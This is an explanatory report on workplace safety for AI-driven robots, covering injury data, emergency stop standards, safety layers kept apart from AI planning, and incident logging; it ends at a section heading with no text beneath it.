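# Incident logs, emergency stops and routine safety reviews for AI-driven robots at work

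## Robots at work, the injuries they cause and who is responsible for safety

A physical AI system is a machine that senses and moves in the real world, with AI controlling at least part of what it does. Examples include a cart that finds its own way through a warehouse and a humanoid robot that carries bins. These machines now work near people in factories, warehouses and hospitals and on building sites. Many of those workplaces already had decades of experience with older industrial robots, which repeat a fixed program and use no AI. Most of the evidence on robot injuries comes from the older robots.

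Robots are becoming more common. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) estimates that a record 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots that year, and manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 service robots for professional use, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. These totals include robots with and without AI.

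### The machines, and what AI does in them

The most familiar type is the fixed arm, a jointed arm on a stationary base with a gripper, welding torch or other tool at its end. It welds, paints or loads other machines, usually behind a fence. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a technical manual that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wrote mainly for its inspectors, distinguishes such installations from collaborative ones, in which the arm works directly with people. A collaborative arm needs protection other than a fence, such as slowing down as someone approaches or limiting the force with which it can hit them. The danger depends as much on the tool and the task as on the arm, and OSHA warns that even a robot that lifts only 3 kilograms can do very dangerous work.

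Mobile robots drive themselves around a site, and some carry an arm. One example is Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads trailers and containers. Stretch robots have moved 50 million boxes and handle about 800,000 cases a week across all customers, according to company figures in Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). Driverless forklifts are also mobile robots, and they are heavy enough to crush a person in a collision.

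Humanoids, which have a roughly human build, are the newest robots at work and still the rarest. The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik aim to put up to 1,000 of them into warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) found that shipments had quadrupled during the year but that most of the machines were still in laboratories and showrooms.

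AI runs only part of each of these machines. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety research on AI-driven robots, divides such a system into four layers. The bottom layer is the sensors, motors and power supply. The second is the operating system, the drivers and the software that passes messages between components. The third handles perception, planning and control, and this is the layer that uses learned models. The top layer is mostly outside the robot, in the cloud services that train models, gather data from a fleet and send out software updates.

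Some of the learned functions are now common. IFR's *Position paper on AI in robotics* lists image recognition for sorting and inspection, and navigation that combines laser-scanner and camera data into a map. Reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves its grasping or its choice of path by trial and error, is still emerging in industry. In the newest designs, a single model takes in camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs movements. A fixed arm that replays a taught program is not an AI system under the definition Feng and colleagues use, but the same arm becomes one if it is fitted with a camera and a learned model for picking parts out of a bin.

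The two lower layers have traditionally handled safety functions. Functional safety, the engineering discipline of preventing harm from hardware faults and software errors, developed there. OSHA notes that the safety-related parts of a robot's controls must meet stricter design and testing requirements than the rest. The aim is for a scanner that stops a cart when someone steps in front of it to work whatever route the AI has planned.

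Robots made unexpected movements before AI controlled them. OSHA points out that a conventional program can contain motions so infrequent that workers do not expect them, and that a change in the workpiece or the surroundings can alter how the arm moves. Learned control makes unexpected movement harder to manage because the robot adjusts to its sensor readings, producing movements that nobody specified in advance.

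### Manufacturer, integrator and employer

Three parties share responsibility for safety. The manufacturer builds the robot. The integrator, often a separate engineering company, combines it with grippers, conveyors, sensors and guards into an installation for a particular job. The employer runs the installation. An employer that does its own integration also takes on the integrator's duties.

The main US safety standard for industrial robots, R15.06, follows the same division. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) describes the 2025 edition as covering the robot in Part 1, the installation in Part 2 and the user in Part 3. The user part is new. The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a trade body, developed it with US and Canadian experts to fill a gap in the international standards, according to The Robot Report's *A3 releases full three-part national safety standard for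 industrial robots* (2026). Mobile robots have a parallel standard, R15.08, and A3 (2026) published its user part in April 2026. Detailed American standards for the people who run robots, rather than build them, are therefore about a year old.

Before a new installation starts up, the integrator should test it on site and the employer should verify the result. After that, OSHA's manual makes the employer responsible for keeping the installation in the condition that passed. It recommends periodic tests of whether the robot still stops quickly enough for its safety distances and whether the safety settings are still correct. A quick way to check the settings is to compare checksums, short codes computed from the settings, which will differ if anyone has changed a setting since the last inspection. OSHA also advises employers to keep records of these tests.

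This matters because sites change after the integrator has left. Robotics & Automation News (2026) explained the need for Part 3 by noting that risks often come from how a site uses, reconfigures or maintains a robot over time, and not from the robot itself. Mobile robots are the clearest example. ANSI explains that the manufacturer designs a mobile robot for a specified operating environment, documents that environment, and assumes that the people around the robot have been trained. The user part of the standard covers the current environment, which no longer matches the specified one when someone moves a row of racks or untrained agency staff start on the night shift. The employer is usually the only one of the three parties able to notice such changes.

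### The hierarchy of controls and the three practices

Safety professionals rank protective measures in a hierarchy of controls. Removing the hazard comes first, followed by engineering measures. Many of these are safeguards, meaning guards, sensors or control functions that protect people without requiring them to act. Rules, training and protective equipment come last because they work only if people behave as planned every time.

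Robot standards use a three-step version of the hierarchy of controls, which OSHA presents alongside the general one. The manufacturer designs hazards out, the integrator adds safeguards, and the employer manages the remaining risk through safe working procedures, supervision, work permits, training and protective equipment. The employer therefore relies mostly on the measures that the hierarchy ranks as least effective, although OSHA notes that these are sometimes the right ones, as with protective gear against heat.

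An incident is an unplanned event involving a robot that causes injury or damage, such as a cart running over a worker's foot. A near miss is an unplanned event involving a robot that could have caused injury or damage but did not, as when the worker pulls the foot away in time.

The three practices are these:

- An incident log is the record a site keeps of incidents, near misses and unexpected stops, with what staff did about each.
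- An emergency stop is a stop that a person triggers by a single action, usually by pressing a red button, to avert or reduce harm.
- A recurring safety review is a short check or meeting, on a fixed schedule or after a set trigger, at which staff examine hazards, logged events and safeguards.

A toolbox talk, a safety discussion of about 5 to 15 minutes with a work crew, is one form of review. OSHA mentions daily toolbox talks alongside procedures and training, which puts them low in the hierarchy of controls, and logs presumably belong there too. The emergency stop is an engineering control, but somebody has to press it. Low-ranked practices can still be valuable, since a site can decide to install a better guard because of an entry in a log.

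### Deaths and injuries in US records

The standard US codes for the source of a workplace injury had no separate category for robots in the years covered here, so researchers have had to search written accident descriptions for them. Layne (2023) did this in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, using the national census of fatal work injuries, which draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government files. Layne searched the descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", read each hit, and confirmed 41 robot-related deaths in 26 years.

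Of the 41 deaths, 34 involved stationary robots and seven involved mobile ones. In 32 cases, the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance, and when the description named the task, it was usually a small one, such as clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. A larger share of the descriptions from later years mentioned maintenance, but those descriptions were also more detailed, so the rise may not be real.

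Maintenance is dangerous because it brings a person inside the fence, often with the power on. In a 1984 case, a worker entered the robot cell of a die-casting system without lockout, the procedure of cutting and locking off a machine's energy so that it cannot start while someone works on it. The arm struck and killed the worker. In another case, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started again. OSHA describes an accident in which a service worker wiped a dirty reflector while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor, now clean, sent the signal to resume, and the robot struck the worker. Because of cases like these, Layne advises keeping people out of the guarded area around traditional robots, and shutting down and locking out completely for any non-routine job.

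Non-fatal injuries differ somewhat from fatal ones. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in OSHA's Severe Injury Reports for 2015 to 2022, which employers file after the most severe non-fatal injuries. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of the accidents, which caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots were involved in the other 23, which caused 27 injuries, mostly fractures to the legs and feet. After analysing the accident descriptions for patterns in tasks and causes, they concluded that guards and collision-avoidance systems need to detect individual limbs and extremities, which a sensor that reliably detects a standing adult may still miss.

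The largest collection covers mostly minor injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the claims of a state insurer that covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. Three reviewers independently judged each of the 2,399 claims found by keyword, and 1,076 were classed as robot-related. Of these, 917 (85%) were medical-only, meaning that the worker needed treatment but missed no more than seven days of work. Contact with objects or equipment accounted for 623 of the 1,076 claims, which also included 222 cases of overexertion, such as a back strain from loading parts, and 114 slips, trips and falls.

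Annual claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the robot safety standards published from 2006 onwards may have helped. The timing fits, but there are other possible explanations, including fewer people on the factory floor. The pandemic also interrupted production in 2020, the last year of the series.

Staffing agencies accounted for 114 of the claims, and 98 of those came from temporary workers placed in manufacturing. For temporary workers, the agency is a fourth party in addition to the three above. Under US guidance, the agency and the host employer should share responsibility for safety.

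Suresh and colleagues classed 815 of the Ohio claims, about three-quarters of the total, as "collaborative", but this is not a count of injuries from the purpose-built arms that work without a fence. The reviewers coded from descriptions of one to three sentences, and their category included assembly, material handling, inspection and welding. Welders and related trades were the largest occupational group among the claimants, so many of the machines were probably ordinary welding robots with a person working close by. The 2025 edition of R15.06 replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", on the reasoning that the robot is only one part of the interaction.

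### How far the numbers reach

Mobile robots account for 17% of the deaths in Layne's study, 30% of the severe accidents that Sanders and colleagues found and 6% of the Ohio claims. The 30% comes from the most recent period, but it is weak evidence of a growing danger because the three sources differ in severity and region as well as years. Layne's search terms also did not include "AMR", the usual abbreviation for an autonomous mobile robot.

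The larger problem is that none of these figures is a rate. The natural way to calculate one is to divide incidents by robot-hours, the total hours that all the robots in a group have operated. Ten incidents in 10,000 robot-hours is a much worse record than ten in a million. Deaths in Layne's data held steady at seven to nine in each period of five or six years, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. Each robot may have become safer, but worldwide installations are a poor substitute for robot-hours in American plants, and 41 deaths are too few to support much of a trend. The counts are also too low, for reasons explained later in the discussion of how complete logs are.

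Neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues coded whether AI helped control the machine. Most of Layne's cases appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, and the Ohio claims end in 2020 and the severe injury reports in 2022. Some of their findings should still apply to AI-driven robots, because a heavy arm breaks bones in the same way whatever software moves it, and people will still have to clear jams. It is much less clear how often a robot with learned control will move unexpectedly in an unfenced space. CDC's *Robotics in the Workplace* lists unexpected contact, distraction and mental stress among the risks of robots that work close to people, and says these risks "may not yet be fully understood".

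### Four views on what to rely on

Employers have to decide where to put their safety effort without good data on the machines they are buying. One view is that they should rely on built-in safeguards and keep the emergency stop as a backup. A second is that they should log every incident and near miss on site, so that small events give warning of serious ones. A third is that they should hold short, regular reviews, because hazards come to light when the people who work beside the robot talk about them often. The fourth is that a single site sees too few serious events to learn from, so companies should put theirs into a shared log, an incident record that people outside the company can read or learn from.

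An employer can do all four, but people disagree about which deserves the most trust. Much of the disagreement is about facts. Can a person reach the button and stop the robot in time? Do logs capture most of what happens, and do minor events predict serious injuries? Do logs, reviews and reporting rules reduce injuries? If a robot has run for a year without hurting anyone, how much does that record show about its safety just after a software update?

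## The case for relying on built-in safeguards, with the emergency stop as backup

Machine safety engineers hold that protection should not depend on anyone noticing a danger, deciding what to do or remembering a rule. An emergency stop does, because somebody has to see the danger, understand it, and reach and press the button before the robot arrives. A scanner that stops a cart when a person steps in front of it doesn't need anyone's attention, so it works just as well when workers are tired at the end of a night shift.

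The accidents OSHA describes show why an emergency stop button often doesn't help. The service worker who wiped the dirty reflector was standing beside a motionless robot, and the first sign of danger was the arm moving. In another case, a worker walked into a robot's working area during automatic operation, and the back of the arm pinned the worker against a "safety pole". OSHA lists two possible causes: guarding that let a person enter without triggering a protective stop, and a badly placed pole that created a spot where the arm could crush someone. A machine-safety engineer would fix the guarding and move the pole. A nearby button would have helped only if the pinned worker could reach it or a colleague was watching.

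The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) takes the same position in *Safety of machinery* (2015), its emergency stop standard, usually known as ISO 13850. The standard classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure and forbids designers to use it as a substitute for safeguards. An earlier edition, ISO (1996), called it a "backup measure". The current edition also requires a design that lets people press the button without first considering the consequences. People would hesitate if a stop could drop a heavy part onto a colleague, so the designer has to deal with that risk in advance.

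Reliability requirements also rank the protective stop above the emergency stop. The first two parts of R15.06 are the American version of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). The 2025 edition of Part 2 gives each safety function a default performance level (PL), a grade for how rarely the function may fail dangerously. The default is PL c for an emergency stop and the stricter PL d for a protective stop, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. PL c allows up to three dangerous failures per million hours of operation, and PL d fewer than one. A designer can choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment. Sources disagree on how binding the defaults are. IBF Solutions calls the annex that lists them informative,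 meaning guidance, while the component maker IDEC lists it as normative, meaning part of the requirements.

### Types of stop

The machine's own safety system triggers a protective stop, for example when somebody opens a gate or crosses a light beam.

In a monitored standstill, the robot holds still with its motors powered while the safety system checks that it stays still. OSHA describes its use where people step in and out of a robot's space. The robot may restart automatically once sensors confirm that the space is empty, which saves time and reduces wear on the power switches. Any movement during the standstill triggers an immediate stop. The arrangement depends on the sensors detecting the person for the whole visit. If they miss someone crouching behind a fixture, the robot could start with that person beside it. According to Mitsubishi Electric, Part 2 of ISO 10218 requires an emergency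 stop in every installation but monitored standstill only in particular situations.

The 2025 edition also calls for a normal stop for routine use, such as at the end of a shift. It has to bring the robot to rest safely, without dropping the load. IBF Solutions explains that one purpose is to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. If a crew uses the emergency stop before every break, its use no longer indicates that something went wrong, and the site's records fill up with false emergencies.

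Engineers also classify stops by what happens to the power, using three categories from IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Schneider Electric reproduces the definitions of Categories 0 and 1, and JVL's motor manual *Integrated Servo Motors MAC050* quotes the one for Category 2.

| Stop category | How the machine stops | Power to the motors afterwards | Allowed for an emergency stop |
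|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Off | Yes |
| 1 | The controls slow the machine to a halt, then the power goes off | Off | Yes |
| 2 | The controls slow the machine to a halt | On | No |

A monitored standstill is a Category 2 stop. An emergency stop has to be Category 0 or 1, as Control Design's *What is an emergency stop?* (2023) explains, and most are Category 1.

Cutting the power at once may leave a heavy, fast-moving part coasting for longer than it would take to brake under power. An abrupt stop can also topple an unstable load, so Control Design recommends a gradual Category 1 stop for such machines. Some equipment should stay powered throughout the stop. ISO gives the examples of brakes and magnetic chucks; a magnetic chuck holds a workpiece in place and would release it if it lost power.

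### What the button does

The emergency stop button latches, so once pressed it stays in and the machine stays stopped, whatever start commands it receives. To reset the button, a person twists it or pulls it out, or on some devices presses a separate blue button. Under ISO 13850, the reset must not start the machine. It only allows somebody to start it with a separate command.

Protecting a worker inside the machine from unexpected start-up requires lockout, with the worker keeping the key. A latched emergency stop is not enough, because a colleague who does not know anyone is inside can reset the button and press start. ISO therefore states that an emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up.

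Each button normally has to stop the whole machine. ISO allows exceptions where stopping everything would create new dangers or needlessly disrupt production, so a button may cover one section or a group of machines. The person pressing it must then be able to tell what it stops, which is harder with mobile robots than with a fenced arm. A worker caught between two carts may press the button on one while the other keeps coming, and a button on the wall could plausibly stop one cart, one aisle or the entire fleet. Buttons also have to be within reach. Control Design recommends putting one at every operator station and using a risk assessment to find other locations, often entrances and places where people and machines work together.

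Wireless buttons solve part of the problem of reach. Mark Eitzman, a safety manager interviewed by Control Design, suggests that maintenance staff who troubleshoot live equipment should carry one. But a portable button with a flat battery or no connection looks like a working one. ISO (1996) warned about this for detachable control pendants. IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026) adds requirements for illuminated buttons that change colour to show whether they are active.

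The circuit behind the button can fail too. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required PL d and a "Category 3" design for safety controls in general. Category 3, which is unrelated to stop categories, means a single fault must not disable the safety function. Designers usually meet it with two separate circuits, either of which can cut the power alone. If one contact welds shut, the other circuit still stops the robot, and the controls detect the mismatch and block a restart. The 2025 edition largely drops this general requirement. A single circuit made of proven components can reach PL c, so a designer who follows the new default may have less reason to duplicate the emergency stop circuit.

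### An emergency stop procedure

The standards deal mainly with the equipment. Employers mostly decide what people do after someone presses the button, and OSHA advises them to write an emergency procedure. The steps below combine the standards' requirements and OSHA's guidance with some practical additions.

1. Anyone who sees a danger presses the button, without asking permission. This has to include temporary workers and visitors. OSHA recommends awareness training for people who merely pass through, such as cleaners, and that training is a good time to show them where the buttons are and what each one stops. Nobody should face blame for a press that turns out to have been unnecessary.

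2. Trained staff free anyone who is trapped, while one person guards the button so that nobody resets it. With the power off, the robot's brakes may hold the arm against the person. ISO's *Robotics*, which is Part 1 of ISO 10218, has clauses on moving a robot without drive power, both in its design requirements and in its list of what the instruction handbook must cover. Staff need to have practised this beforehand, because releasing a brake can also let a raised arm drop.

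3. Before anyone starts inspecting or repairing the robot, they lock it out and release its stored energy. OSHA warns that capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders can hold dangerous energy after the supply is off. It also describes a case in which a worker accidentally switched on an assembly robot that a colleague was servicing, and the arm struck the colleague's hand. Proper lockout would have prevented it.

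4. Somebody saves the data before a restart can overwrite it. For an AI-driven robot, this means the camera and scanner recordings from before the stop, the fault messages, the safety settings, and the versions of the software and the learned model. Without them, it may be impossible to tell whether the model misread the scene, a scanner missed a person or somebody leaned on the button.

5. A competent person inspects the machine and looks for the cause. Under ISO 13850, the manufacturer's instructions have to require an inspection before reset. The temptation is to skip it. OSHA lists time pressure as a hazard in its own right, because people in a hurry to resume production miss steps and fail to notice where their colleagues are.

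6. A named person authorises the restart after checking that everybody is out and the safeguards are back in place. An operator then resets the button and gives the start command as two separate actions.

7. Between emergencies, staff test the button on a schedule. They press it while the machine is running, confirm that the machine stops and check that the reset works. Each test puts some strain on the equipment, so Eitzman advises setting the frequency by the risk, with more tests where an injury would be more likely or more severe.

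### Keeping the AI apart from the safety layer

Learned control adds a reason to prefer simple, built-in safeguards, because it can produce movements that nobody specified. A safety function can be far simpler than the model that plans the movements. For example, one mandatory function in Part 2 of ISO 10218 limits the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres per second. It measures the speed and enforces the limit regardless of why the AI planned a faster movement.

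Engineers therefore let the AI plan the movements and put a separate safety-rated layer between the plan and the motors. This layer has its own sensors and a few fixed rules, and it can slow the robot or cut the power whatever the AI is doing. A planning mistake should then delay work instead of injuring someone, provided that the sensors detect the person. The company can also update the model without changing the safety layer. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) states this position in its title.

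A simple safety layer stops the robot too often. A scanner that cannot tell a person from a pallet has to stop the robot for both. This hardly matters in a fenced cell, but in a busy aisle it can make the robot useless. The chipmaker NVIDIA argues that traditional safety, built for structured spaces, no longer works once robots operate outside cages, and that "AI-driven safety is the key".

NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, a package of safety hardware and software, in June 2026. According to NVIDIA, part of its chip is a "safety island" with its own power, clock and connections, physically isolated from the processors that run the AI. The island runs a finite state machine, a program with a fixed set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. It can stop the robot or change its speed, using information from AI software that tracks people and vehicles through cameras around the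 site. A separate monitor checks the camera images for conditions that make the AI unreliable, such as dimmed lights, steam or a blocked lens. If the monitor finds any, the system falls back to a safe state.

NVIDIA's main example is a driverless forklift loading a trailer. The forklift's own sensors can mistake the trailer walls and cargo for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. With Halos, site cameras monitor the loading area. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras detect no workers in the area, the system switches off the forklift's onboard safety functions, then switches them back on when a worker enters. NVIDIA concludes that "safety and productivity are no longer in tension". The certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept.

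That goes too far, because the state machine, though simple and isolated, acts on an AI system's finding that nobody is there. If the cameras miss a worker in good light, the monitor may have nothing to flag, and the onboard scanner that might have detected the worker is off. NVIDIA reduces this risk by combining several camera views, requiring high confidence and discarding late data. Its account doesn't include the figure an employer would most need, which is how often the system still misses a person. In this example, the AI not only plans movement but also helps decide when the simpler layer that supervises it is on.

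Certification provides some reassurance. NVIDIA's own inspection laboratory checks whether a robot maker has integrated Halos correctly, and the maker then takes the result to an outside body for final certification. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (2026) calls the scheme "a platform play" and compares it to the "Intel Inside" stickers on computers. An employer should give more weight to the outside certificate for the finished robot than to the Halos name.

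Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, was the first company to adopt Halos. The Digit model it described in March 2025 had fairly conventional safety equipment: a Category 1 stop, emergency stop buttons on the robot and on a wireless pendant, and a safety PLC, an industrial computer built for safety functions. The PLC met PL d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, but Digit still had to work behind barriers.

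The Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work near people. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that it uses AI and new sensors to detect people, and stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision. Agility says a software-based safety control triggers this response. Sitting is an unusual protective action, but a legged robot that loses power can fall on someone, a problem covered in a later section. Claims Journal also notes that humanoids with legs are less predictable near people than similar machines on wheels.

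Here, AI performs the safety function, which is detecting people. Agility Robotics accepts that this creates new duties. In *Built for the Real World*, it commits to measuring how well its AI models perform, finding the causes of their failures and watching deployed robots for model drift, a loss of accuracy as conditions change. Results from unfenced work will take time. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, but the earlier robots worked behind barriers, so those hours are weak evidence of how the Digit 5 will behave without them.

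The standards leave a gap at the same point. Since 7 September 2026, manufacturers that follow ISO 10218:2025 have been legally presumed in the EU to meet the safety requirements it covers. But both Part 1 and Part 2 (ISO's *Robotics*, 2025) exclude hazards from the movement of a mobile base. The standard therefore partly covers an arm on a cart, but not the danger of the cart running someone over. For humanoids, Agility has proposed a new ISO standard on "dynamically stable" robots, which must keep balancing to stay upright. From 20 January 2027, new EU machinery rules will require conformity checks for machines with "self-evolving behavior", though SiliconANGLE points out that the rules do not describe how to certify such a machine.

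### Safeguards that people bypass or outgrow

The main objection to relying on safeguards is that they protect people only while they are in place, correctly set and suited to the job. Workers tape over sensors and prop gates open when a safeguard gets in the way. OSHA tells its inspectors to check that nobody has disabled or removed safeguards, which suggests that it expects to find cases where someone has. It gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how common this is.

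Wrong settings are harder to see than a propped-open gate. On a collaborative arm that relies on limiting force and pressure, the safe limit depends on the speed, the body part and the shape of whatever touches the person. If an integrator tests an arm carrying rounded plastic housings and the employer later uses it for sharp metal brackets, the pressure on a worker's hand could rise above the limit even if the arm, the program and the force setting stayed the same. Because the surroundings also affect the risk, OSHA wants a separate assessment even for two identical robots in the same plant. One may stand next to a wall where it could trap someone.

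Defenders of built-in safeguards argue that bypassing is often a sign of poor design. A worker who has to clear a jam ten times a shift will find a way around a gate if opening it means a five-minute restart. The designer can reduce the jams, let workers clear them from outside the gate, or use a monitored standstill so that work resumes quickly. A robot that slows down as someone approaches, and stops only if they come close, gives people less reason to interfere with its scanner than one that stops whenever anyone walks past.

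The Texas Department of Insurance's *Robotics Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) also advises a risk assessment before and after installing or updating any robotic system. That would catch the problem with the metal brackets if somebody recognised the new part as a change worth assessing.

Supporters' strongest point is that a worker under enough pressure to defeat a gate is unlikely to be held back by a written rule or a reminder at the start of the shift. A systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, examined in a later section, also supports engineering controls. The risk that workers will defeat safeguards is a good reason to check them, but it does not justify relying on something weaker.

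Safeguards still depend on people. Somebody has to notice when a gate no longer closes or the parts have changed, which is why employers have inspection duties. Sometimes the first sign of a problem is a pattern of harmless stops. If a cart makes a protective stop forty times a shift at the same doorway, somebody will eventually be tempted to shrink its scanner zone. The site can act before then only if it records the stops.

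## The case for logging every incident and near miss on site

Robots seriously injure people so rarely that a single site learns very little by waiting for serious accidents. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with robots or similar machines between 1989 and 2006, three of them fatal. Finland had about 6,000 robots. If all of them had run for the whole period, that would be one severe accident for every 4,300 years of robot operation, and a factory with 20 robots would wait about 200 years for its first. The true rate was probably higher, since the country presumably had fewer robots in the early years and some accidents presumably went unrecorded. But even at ten times that rate, the factory would wait about 20 years.

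Advocates of logging argue that a site has to learn from events that hurt nobody, such as unexpected stops, odd contacts and moments when a person had to step in. *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), a workbook from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says it is often pure luck whether a dangerous condition leads to a near miss or an accident, so both are equally worth investigating. (A later section takes up the harder question of whether minor events also predict serious ones.) Near misses are also easier to investigate. In HSE's example, a worker turns the wrong valve because the valves all look the same. The worker will probably admit this after a near miss, but is more likely to say "I don't know" if a colleague has been scalded.

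The Finnish study gives another reason to log stops. Only about 20% of the accidents happened during undisturbed automatic running, and many happened while somebody was dealing with a disturbance. The study covered older industrial robots in factories, but people also approach a jammed warehouse robot to clear it. The number of stops is therefore a rough measure of how often people come within the robot's reach.

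### Which events to log

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-driven robots, lists events worth recording besides accidents, including near misses, unexpected stops, repeated retries, abnormal contact, human corrections and failed attempts to recover. Some of these matter only as a trend. Suppose a picking arm needs a second try at one box in fifty in March and at one in ten by May. No single retry is a failure, but the increase shows that something has changed. A suction cup may be worn, or the model may be handling a new kind of packaging badly.

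HSE would also include conditions that could injure someone but have not yet led to an event, such as a pallet that hides a doorway from a cart's scanner.

The survey's list also includes "unsafe successes", in which the robot completes its task but breaks a safety limit. A cart might deliver its bin on time after passing a worker at full speed in a zone where it should have slowed down. The production system records a normal delivery, and if the worker was looking the other way, nobody knows the cart was going too fast. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that a robot arm can keep behaving unsafely while its tasks still succeed, and that an early mistake may have no visible effect until the arm touches something several steps later.

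Finding unsafe successes requires software that checks speed, force and distance against their limits on every run, including successful ones. If a company retrains its model on successful runs without finding the unsafe ones, it may train the robot to repeat them.

Some events need only an automatic record. Twenty carts that each make 40 protective stops a shift produce 800 records, too many for staff to read one by one. The robots can record these stops automatically, and staff can write a full entry when a person was close by, when the robot touched someone or broke a limit, or when stops cluster in one place. The site also needs to record robot-hours so that it can turn these counts into rates.

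### What an entry contains

National statistics will not fill in the details later. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), quoted by Claims Journal (2019), complained that injury data systems lack detailed information on how robot incidents happen. The site has to write the details down itself, while people still remember them. A useful entry contains:

- the exact time and place, and what the robot and the people nearby were doing
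- everyone within the robot's reach, including temporary workers and visitors, and how close they were
- the individual robot, its tool and load, and the versions of its software, learned model and safety settings
- the sensor data, the movement that the controls commanded and the movement that the robot made
- the type of stop, the device or person that triggered it, and how the robot restarted
- the injury, if any, and the worst injury that the event could realistically have caused
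- the causes, the corrective action, the person who owns that action and the date it closed.

A log should record both commanded and actual movement, because the difference between them narrows down the fault. If an arm swung towards a worker as commanded, the mistake lies in perception or planning. If the controls commanded a stop and the arm kept going, investigators should check the brakes, the motors and the weight of the load. For a robot with a separate safety layer, the log also needs to show what that layer allowed. The survey recommends recording the proposed action, the authorisation decision and the action carried out. With these records, an investigator can distinguish an AI that never planned anything dangerous from one whose dangerous plans the safety layer kept blocking. The two robots may have equally clean injury records, but the second depends entirely on its safety layer.

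Logs are also more useful when they identify the exact machine. HSE warns that otherwise a site may not notice that one piece of equipment has injured people in several places as staff moved it around. This was a problem with ordinary machinery in 2004, and the pattern could be easier to miss with mobile robots, which move around all day.

### Worker reports and machine records

Machine records are precise and don't rely on anyone's memory, but the way a system stores them can mislead investigators. In *Autonomous mobile robot operations logistics* (2026), a published dataset from a single mobile robot, the recording software checked the robot's state at regular intervals but stored it only when a value changed. This saves space, but a long gap normally means that nothing changed, so an investigator could easily mistake a lost connection for a quiet period. A regular "still recording" signal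 would distinguish the two. All the readings in this dataset clearly belong to one robot, but in a fleet, each record needs to identify the robot it came from.

A robot cannot log what it fails to detect. If a cart's sensors miss a worker who jumps out of the way, its log will show a normal trip down an empty aisle. This may be the most important kind of near miss for AI-driven robots, and only the worker knows about it. Workers can also report things the robot's sensors don't measure, such as a colleague taping over a scanner, a shortcut everybody takes when the line is behind, or a movement that frightened someone even though the robot kept its distance.

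People misjudge speeds and distances, and they remember the same event differently. Workers' reports and recordings work best together. For example, if a worker reports that a cart nearly hit someone in aisle 7 at about ten past two, a technician can find the camera recording, which nobody would otherwise have opened.

Logs from different systems can reliably show the order of events only if their clocks agree. The cart, the fleet software, the site cameras and the safety controller may each have their own clock. A cart travelling at 1.5 metres per second covers 3 metres in two seconds, so a two-second error between its clock and a ceiling camera's could make it look as though the worker stepped out after the cart had braked.

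Each entry also needs to include the model version. Otherwise, if the maker updates the model overnight, an engineer may replay the event on the new model, see the robot behave correctly and close the case. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that changes in firmware, camera position, tools or payload can also alter results considerably.

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) tried combining witness accounts with recorded data in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. Volunteers played warehouse staff, and one of them, "Paul", wore an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps the arms to lift. In the script, Paul gets into a scuffle with a colleague, who falls and hurts his back. Later, Paul is lifting alone when a box falls on his face. Two more volunteers, who did not know the script, interviewed everyone and examined the data the exoskeleton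 had recorded once a second.

Accounts of the falling box conflicted. Paul said that the exoskeleton had stopped responding, while a manager thought that Paul was still upset and had made a wrong movement. Every reading dropped to zero at the moment of the accident, which showed that the exoskeleton had lost power, as the script intended. The data were less conclusive about the scuffle. The colleague accused Paul of using the exoskeleton's extra strength to push. The data showed no arm movement at the time, but a fault that day had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the record, so the investigators could not be confident either way.

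One staged accident is weak evidence, and a total loss of power must be among the easiest faults to identify from a recorder's data. Sites will probably face incidents more like the scuffle, where part of the data is missing and two people have reasons to disagree.

Recording also intrudes on workers' privacy, because a cart's cameras film whoever walks past. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even after an organisation replaces names with codes. A reasonable compromise is to keep full recordings only for the minutes around a logged event and delete the rest quickly.

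### Data recorders for robots

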